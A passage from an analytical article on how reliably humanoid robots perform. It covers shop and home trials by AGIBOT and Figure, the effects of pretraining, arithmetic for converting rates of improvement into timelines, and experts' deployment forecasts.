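In November 2026 AGIBOT put six G2 robots to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, again on a live broadcast. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that four of the robots passed and two failed. Together the six completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings, 369 item deliveries, 277 shelf checks and restocking jobs, and 147 coffees.

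One of the two, a cleaning robot, came across a full rubbish bin, turned off its route, went outside the shop and failed to return to its position. The other had to patrol and restock the shelves, and it couldn't keep up with customers' purchases. The Chinese technology site ITHome, cited by NDTV, said it "lacked initiative".

The total of 1,730 can't be turned into a success rate because it counts only tasks that the robots completed. It still includes the tables that the cleaning robot finished, even though the robot then left the building. Greetings, which a robot has few ways to fail, make up 39 percent of the total. The robots also did far less work than in the factory, completing about 12 tasks per robot per hour.

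The difference between the two tests is still striking. A production line brings the same few parts to the same place, and its operators can remove anything that confuses the robot. In a shop, a full bin is ordinary, and a robot that can't handle one well can be out of action even if it cleans tables perfectly. The 99.99 percent from the factory described the G2 on that line, and a shopkeeper could not have used it to predict this result.

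### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran a much more careful test in an open setting in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its humanoid, running a model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. Figure had collected no data in those homes, and the robot had not trained on the toys, towels or bedding it handled.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes strict rules, which Figure fixed in advance:

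- To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with at most a minute for each.
- To fold a towel, it had to bring all four corners to within an inch of one another in under three minutes.
- To make a bed, it had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and leave the fabric smooth.
- Completing part of a task counted for nothing, and any intervention for safety made the attempt a failure.
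- Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task in all 30 homes.

Figure's robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Chance alone could move a result from that many attempts by about five percentage points either way, and the real uncertainty is larger because attempts in the same home tend to succeed or fail together. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody outside the company has peer-reviewed the figures.

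To find out where the 56 percent came from, Figure also trained two policies of the same design on identical data for the three chores. One started from random settings, and the other from a model pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things, recorded by volunteers with a phone app and wearable cameras. Both went through the same evaluation, and the scorers didn't know which policy they were judging. The policy without Index succeeded in 9 percent of attempts (Леви gives 8.3).

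As Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* points out, Figure had trained the robot on all three chores in other places, and only the homes and objects were new. The test therefore shows how well a known skill carries over to a new home, but not whether the robot could learn a new chore by itself.

A whole chore also has many steps, so a 56 percent success rate is better than it looks. If the robot tidied 56 percent of living rooms with 14 toys each, and its success with each toy was independent of the others, it would have succeeded with about 96 percent of the toys. That would equal the rate at Mercedes-Benz, if DeepMind was counting brackets. The 56 percent is an average over three chores, so the rate for living rooms may have been higher or lower. But some of the gap between factories and homes exists because the factories counted single operations while Figure counted whole jobs.

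### Hard tasks in a familiar place

Some low success rates come from the difficulty of the task rather than unfamiliar surroundings. Benjie Holson's Humanoid Olympics is a set of difficult challenges for robots, such as cooking and plating a sunny-side-up egg. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of these tasks by fine-tuning its latest model (training it further on examples of each task). Epoch AI puts the average success rate at about 52 percent and says most of the tasks took under nine hours of extra data.

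Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots can do with cameras alone. He had expected turning a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, which Physical Intelligence's robots don't have.

This wasn't an open setting, though. The robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, so Epoch AI suspects it had trained on those particular locks. Physical Intelligence had several times as much data per task as Generalist's one hour and got about half the success rate, although the two used different robots and models. Task difficulty clearly matters, as does how much changes between attempts.

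These robots did tasks that an expert had thought would need better hardware, which is real progress. But they succeed only about half the time, or about 0.3 nines, so they are still near the start of the march of nines on those tasks.

### What produced the gains?

Several of these results allow a before-and-after comparison, which shows roughly what each ingredient is worth:

| What changed | Failure rate | Nines gained |
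|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GEN-0 on three tasks) | 81% to 36% | 0.35 |
| Pretraining (Helix 2.5 in new homes) | 91% to 44% | 0.3 |
| Practice (π∗0.6 on shirts and espressos) | about halved | 0.3 |
| Everything new in GEN-1 together | 36% to 1% | 1.6 |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts instead of jeans | 25% to 5% | 0.7 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's summary of Physical Intelligence's laundry results: 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Restricting the robot to easy clothes therefore adds more nines than pretraining or practice did in the comparisons that isolate their effects, without improving the robot. A company can choose this restriction deliberately, and it makes sense for a laundry that handles only towels. But a buyer comparing two success rates needs to know which items each robot was tested on.

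Counting nines also understates how much pretraining helps a weak policy. In the new homes, pretraining multiplied the number of finished chores by six, and almost nobody would pay for a robot that succeeds 9 percent of the time. But it removed few failures per hundred attempts compared with the number that remained.

Recovery clearly helps, but its value is the hardest to measure because none of these companies reports success rates with and without it. When a washer slips in its grip, for example, a robot running GEN-1 may put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partly into its slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. Apollo 2 noticed and corrected gaps in its trays at Mercedes-Benz. In Physical Intelligence's bedroom-tidying demonstrations, the robot often failed on its first try, so the result depended on trying again.

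Generalist warns that improvised recoveries can also be a liability. GEN-1 sometimes shakes a bag to settle its contents, or reaches for a falling object, without being taught to. Shaking a bag of washers is harmless, but shaking a bag of eggs would turn a small error into an expensive one. Recovery can therefore make one kind of failure less common while introducing another that is rarer but worse.

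### Do nines carry over to a new setting?

The evidence so far suggests that robots that learn their skills mostly don't stay reliable in new settings, although few companies have tested this directly. AGIBOT's G2 failed about six times in 60,000 factory tasks, but in a shop, two out of six robots were unsatisfactory. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, completed a 200-hour autonomous logistics run, but it relied on data from the places where the robot would work. Epoch AI calls carrying skills over to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck.

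When a robot has a broad job, its success rate depends mainly on its worst common task. If a household's laundry is half T-shirts and half jeans, a robot that folds them at Physical Intelligence's rates, 95 percent for T-shirts and 75 percent for jeans, succeeds with 85 percent of the clothes. Making it perfect on T-shirts would raise that only to 87.5 percent.

Robots become less reliable as they are asked to do a wider range of work, but broader training data makes them more reliable. The broadly pretrained versions of GEN-0 and Helix 2.5 were both much more reliable than the versions that learned only the tasks at hand, even though GEN-0's tasks were narrow. A company can therefore train a general model and still have a reliable robot, but it has to choose how many different jobs and places to promise at a given success rate.

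Some evidence suggests that broad training can also narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar places. Physical Intelligence trained its earlier π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes, and in new homes it performed nearly as well as a model trained in those homes, according to Epoch AI. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says the Mercedes-Benz robots lost very little performance when they moved into the factory, but Infobae's report gives no figures.

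The valuable part of the π0.5 result is its comparison with familiar homes. The accounts of Figure's test don't include one, so it is unclear how many of Helix 2.5's 183 failures came from the unfamiliar homes and how many would have happened anywhere because the chores are long and the scoring is strict. If most came from the unfamiliar homes, more varied training data might remove them. If most would have happened anywhere, Figure would have to make each grasp and fold more reliable, and a robot trained in its owner's living room would fail about as often.

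## What does the argument imply for robotics timelines?

The march of nines affects when robots will be able to work for months, in many different places, with nobody on call to help. It has little bearing on when they will start to earn money, because some already do. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, a robot that succeeds 99 percent of the time today would need three to five more years to reach 99.99 percent. Generalist's progress from GEN-0 to GEN-1 implies about six months, but that estimate is much less trustworthy.

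### Converting a pace into a date

Suppose a robot's failure rate halves every h months. Cutting it to a tenth takes 3.32 halvings, because 2 to the power of 3.32 is 10, so:

months per nine = 3.32 × h

Going from 99 to 99.99 percent means gaining two nines, which takes twice as long:

| Failure rate halves every | Months per nine | From 99 to 99.99 percent | Date, starting in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
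| 1 month | 3.3 | 7 months | mid-2027 |
| 2 months | 6.6 | 13 months | early 2028 |
| 6 months | 20 | 3.3 years | spring 2030 |
| 9 months | 30 | 5 years | end of 2031 |
| 12 months | 40 | 6.6 years | summer 2033 |
| 24 months | 80 | 13 years | early 2040 |

Karpathy's pace of one nine every 20 to 30 months means the failure rate halves every six to nine months. At the pace of Waymo's California disengagement record from 2016 to 2025, which is 188 months per nine, two nines would take about 31 years.

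The formula works only for one task, with one definition of failure, and only if h describes the failure rate. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a Spanish version of a leader in The Economist, cites a measure by which the ability of language models to control robots doubles every two months. Doubling that ability doesn't necessarily halve the failure rate. A robot whose success rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent, for example, cuts its failure rate only from 80 to 60 percent. The measure alone therefore doesn't support a forecast of 99.99 percent success in early 2028, which assumes that the failure rate halves every two months.

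### Why six months is too short

In the five months from GEN-0 to GEN-1, the average success rate on Generalist's three tasks rose from 64 to 99 percent. That is one nine every 3.2 months, so two more would take 6.4 months. GEN-1 came out on 2 April 2026 (The Robot Report, *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI*, 2026), so at that rate the average would reach 99.99 percent in mid-October.

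One problem is that Generalist chose the tasks, and it described the result as mastery of "simple physical tasks". Suppose it had added a fourth task to the three in the average, and GEN-0 had scored 64 percent on it and GEN-1 80 percent (invented figures). GEN-1's average would have dropped to 94 percent, and the time per nine would have doubled to 6.3 months.

Both models in the comparison also had little task-specific data. With ample data, GEN-0 had already reached a peak of 99 percent in certain cases, according to Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. That is weaker than an average of 99 percent, but it suggests that much of the progress between the two models was in needing less data. The best success rate Generalist could reach with plenty of data may have improved much less.

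The company's next model continued in that direction. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published about four months after GEN-1, reports an average success rate of 83 percent on short tasks after five minutes of data per task. With only a 3-to-12-second demonstration and no further training, the average was 59 percent. These results are impressive for so little data, and they don't mean that GEN-1.5 is less reliable than GEN-1. But they are gains in how quickly a robot learns a task, so they can't be used to forecast nines.

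Two data points also aren't enough to tell whether the failure rate is falling steadily or made a single jump. To test for a steady decline, Generalist would have to measure the next nines, and its published runs are too short for that. At 12 seconds a box, 200 boxes take 40 minutes, while proving a 99.99 percent success rate would take about 100 hours of folding without a mistake. A press release from Elite Robots (2026), which supplied the robot arms, again cites the runs of 200 boxes and 1,800 blocks. It also gives a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours, which presumably describes the arm's hardware.

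### Why robots might take as long as cars

Engineers can simulate a movement many times in seconds, but each repetition on a real robot occupies that robot for as long as the movement lasts, according to The Economist's survey of robotics, republished by Hindustan Times. Simulated practice also leaves gaps. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares the resulting robots to a blind gymnast who performs a routine perfectly until a kerb or a small child gets in the way.

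City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a Chinese industry commentary from November 2026, estimates that a general-purpose robot model needs tens of millions of hours of real-machine interaction data, and that only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. At eight hours a day, 100 robots would need 34 years to collect ten million hours, but 10,000 robots would need about four months. So the data shortage shrinks quickly if companies can sell enough robots.

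Fleet growth alone may not be enough for the later nines. The same commentary forecasts that Chinese humanoid shipments will rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, doubling every 6.7 months. If total robot experience grew that fast and reliability followed Duane's typical slope of 0.5, each nine would take 44 months. Two nines would take more than seven years and 10,000 times the experience. If all of that experience came from shipping more robots, factories would by then be making 625 million humanoids a year, several times the world's output of cars. Robots could gain some of it by working longer hours, since many now do little, but the later nines would probably also require a better way of learning from each hour.

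Robots may be able to learn from fewer hours of data. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as the largest language models, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. He meant that robots lack physical experience, but the child gathered that data in roughly 16,000 waking hours, far fewer than the 500,000 hours of robot data that already exist. If robots could learn as efficiently as children, hours of data would stop being the bottleneck, though nobody knows how to make them do so.

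Hardware also wears out. Wires that bend repeatedly eventually break, and Reflex, a Brooklyn robot maker, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, a robot working nonstop would reach that number in under eight months. Breakdowns are rare compared with fumbled grasps, but each one takes longer to fix. If the order-packing robot broke down every 1,000 hours and took two days to repair (invented figures), it would lose 4.6 percent of its working time. At 99.9 percent success and one minute of help per failure, it would lose only 0.3 percent to failed packing. Adding another nine to the policy's success rate would then hardly increase the robot's output.

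Durable robots are possible. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) mentions a Sawyer robot from his former company that had run for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory shut it down in 2025. But that robot stood in one place, and today's humanoids have many more moving parts.

Each new site or object can bring new failures. At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, Leju Robotics' humanoids couldn't hold the parts steadily at first, and engineers put them through about 15,000 practice grasps. The robots then needed more data to cope with oil on the floor, changing light and people walking past. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse, a robot made by Galbot took about 40 seconds to move each box, and the company had to train it on every new product, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time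 soon* (2026). The article argues that conventional machines already do most tasks valuable enough to justify so much effort. If that is right, general-purpose robots will spread only as fast as companies can reduce the work of preparing them for each new job.

Self-driving is the main precedent for a long wait. In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls watching a talk about a car driving itself near Munich in 1987 and riding in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. Waymo's service is still tiny compared with the number of cars in San Francisco. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use after a working product exists, hardware takes longer, and technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of large-scale deployment.

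A reader suggested in the comments that these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". His examples are real, but he selected them, so they don't prove that every technology must be slow. He was himself surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launch total grew 38 percent a year for eight years, a rate he considers very fast for complex hardware. If robot experience grew that fast, each additional nine would take 14 years at Duane's typical slope.

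### Why robots might be quicker

Many robot failures do little harm. A robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again, so a laundry can use it with far fewer nines than a taxi company needs. At Karpathy's pace, robots could take on a job 20 to 30 months sooner for each nine it doesn't need. Infobae's article predicts that the robot revolution will begin in American kitchens and laundry rooms, because the chores there are simple and don't need a robot strong enough to be dangerous.

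Brooks disagrees about the danger, because a walking robot can fall on someone. He estimates that the harm it can do rises roughly with the cube of its weight, so a robot half as heavy is about an eighth as dangerous. But light robots can't carry much or support an elderly person, and an emergency stop that cuts the power can make a balancing robot fall over. The same home robot may therefore need one or two nines for folding shirts and many more for not falling on a toddler. A wheeled base removes most of this problem, and Reflex's two-metre robot already has one.

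People can also help remotely while reliability improves. Some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to supervise small fleets of delivery vehicles that mostly drive themselves. The companies can then earn revenue from the vehicles before they are reliable, and collect training data from every difficult moment.

But remote help can fail when many machines need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog that left stationary cars blocking intersections. Brooks's own company, Robust AI, avoids the problem by having no remote operators for its warehouse robots. When one goes the wrong way, anyone nearby can grab it and steer. That works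 in a warehouse full of staff and might work in a home while the owner is there.

Falling prices also help, because a cheaper robot can pay for itself even if it fails more often and needs more hours of human help. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Unitree fell 72 percent, from about $82,600 in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025.

### Do robots get common sense for free?

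Patel objected to Karpathy's driving analogy because newer AI models already provide much of the perception and common sense that self-driving teams had to build. Such a model should respond somewhat sensibly to a person waving cars down the road, even if nobody trained it for that. Using AI in a new field might therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

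Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gives a similar account of robotics in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. He recalls that robots trained to turn camera images directly into actions often failed when a task needed common sense. A robot would have had to experience everything in the world to learn common sense from its own actions. Starting from a model that had already learned from the internet removed much of that need. OpenAI's Astra was not designed to control robots, but it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera.

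Karpathy only partly accepted the objection. He agreed that a single model now has more general intelligence, and that a special-purpose system like a self-driving car may be harder to build because it doesn't come out of a larger general effort. But he wasn't sure how much that generality provides without extra work, because the models still have many gaps that people will have to fill.

He also rejected the idea that self-driving took ten years, because he doesn't think it will be finished until it operates at such a scale that people no longer need a licence. He listed work that better perception wouldn't remove, including making the cars economical, settling the law and insurance, and dealing with public reactions such as people putting traffic cones on Waymos. Robots will probably face versions of all these problems.

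Karpathy agreed with Patel that software should spread faster than cars, since running another copy of an AI model costs far less than building another car. But robots also have to be built, so they don't share this advantage.

The results so far support both of them. Broad pretraining raised the share of chores that Figure's robot finished in unfamiliar homes from 9 to 56 percent, so Patel is right that a new robot no longer starts from nothing. But that gain is only about 0.3 nines. No published test shows whether pretraining also speeds up the step from 99 to 99.9 percent, and the driving analogy depends mostly on those later nines.

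### What forecasters expect

Forecasts for robots refer to very different events, so they can look more contradictory than they are:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | First useful commercial deployment | Expected after about five years; happened in 2025 |
| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph | A robot that can assemble copies of itself | Before the end of 2028 |
| Experts cited by Infobae | First million humanoids in American homes | 2031 to 2041 |
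| City News Service | Humanoids wiring, welding, painting and polishing cars | 2034 at the earliest |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 |
| Brooks | A robot that can get around almost any American home | 2030 at the earliest, 2035 for an affordable one |
| Kevin Kelly | A third of vehicles driving with no human help | 2036 or later |
| Understanding AI | Humanoids matching human workers | Many years, perhaps decades |

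Soon after Physical Intelligence released its π∗0.6 model in November 2025, Hausman said the founders had expected to wait about five years before a robot could do something valuable in a commercial setting, but had reached that point sooner, about two months before he spoke. They don't claim that other uses will come as quickly. Hausman thought homes, and jobs where a failure could be catastrophic, might not be the best places to start. His colleague Tobi Springenberg said that many uses still have a "really, really long tail of things that can go wrong".

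Gajewski, whose company Pantograph is a robotics lab in California, argues that once a robot can reliably do a series of dexterous acts, AI models will already be able to chain them into complex jobs. But if assembling a robot took 500 steps (an invented figure), each step would have to succeed 99.98 percent of the time to finish nine robots out of ten. Starting from 99 percent, Pantograph would have to gain a nine every 14 months to meet Gajewski's date, which is faster than Karpathy's pace but much slower than Generalist's jump.

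Understanding AI's article also gives reasons to doubt that planning will be so easy to add. People often change a plan because of something they notice while working, but a robot with separate models for planning and movement might not. Physical Intelligence's latest model can remember at most about 15 minutes of its own work. But Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics startup Genesis AI, agrees with Gajewski. He expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning and thinks robotics companies should focus on tasks that take five to ten minutes.

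City News Service doesn't explain its estimate of eight years for welding and wiring. At Karpathy's pace, eight years would add three to five nines to the 98 percent that ZhaoFeng's robots already achieve, which seems more than most factory jobs need. Either the estimate assumes slower progress, or the main obstacles are dexterity and speed rather than reliability.

Brooks, who has built humanoids since 1992, is the most persistent sceptic. In September 2025 he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers on equal terms within decades. In January 2026 he predicted that the dexterity of robots at work would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly. His disagreement with Hausman is partly about hardware. Hausman says that robots lack intelligence rather than hardware, because remotely controlled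 robots could clean a whole house more than a decade ago. Brooks thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing.

In his most recent forecast update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he wrote that even his 2030 date for robots getting around homes was in "real danger" because he had seen no laboratory demonstration. Figure tested its robot in 30 rented homes later that year, but the test measured three chores, not whether the robot could get around a cluttered, lived-in house. Brooks says his forecasts since 2018 have been slightly too optimistic overall. However, he scores them himself, and most take the form "no earlier than", which is easier to get right than an exact date. He also sells a competing kind of robot, just as the makers that forecast early dates have humanoids to sell.

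Most roboticists may lean towards his view. Nautilus reports that 80 percent of about 3,000 people at a robotics debate said robots wouldn't replace human workers soon. The question had no date, so the answer is hard to compare with these forecasts.

### Paid work and unattended work

The first paid jobs need few nines. ZhaoFeng's robots have handled more than 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, with a success rate above 98 percent. That is up to 1.2 failures an hour, but according to the City News Service commentary, accuracy and mean time between failures already meet the required standard. The next goal is speed, because the robots take 35 to 40 seconds per part and a skilled worker takes about 15. Tau Robotics, in San Francisco, already charges $60 an hour to clean homes with a humanoid, and collects training data during the work. Paid work is still a small part of the market, though.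 The research firm Counterpoint estimates over 60 percent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or data collection.

Even a million home robots wouldn't have to be very reliable. Suppose each works two hours a day, spread evenly around the clock, and needs help for 8 percent of that time, as Weave's laundry robots did. About 83,000 robots would be working at any moment, and about 6,700 people would be busy helping them. A large company could employ that many. With 100 million robots, about 670,000 people would be busy helping at any moment.

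Kelly imagines one person looking after 100,000 self-driving cars. For home robots to reach that ratio on the same assumptions, the time spent helping each one would have to fall by a factor of 667. If every intervention stayed the same length, that would take 2.8 more nines, or about five to seven years at Karpathy's pace. But this estimate starts from Weave's robots, which do one job in a laundromat. If a general-purpose home robot now needed help 40 percent of the time, reaching the same ratio would take 14 to 21 months longer, assuming its makers could keep up that pace in other people's homes.
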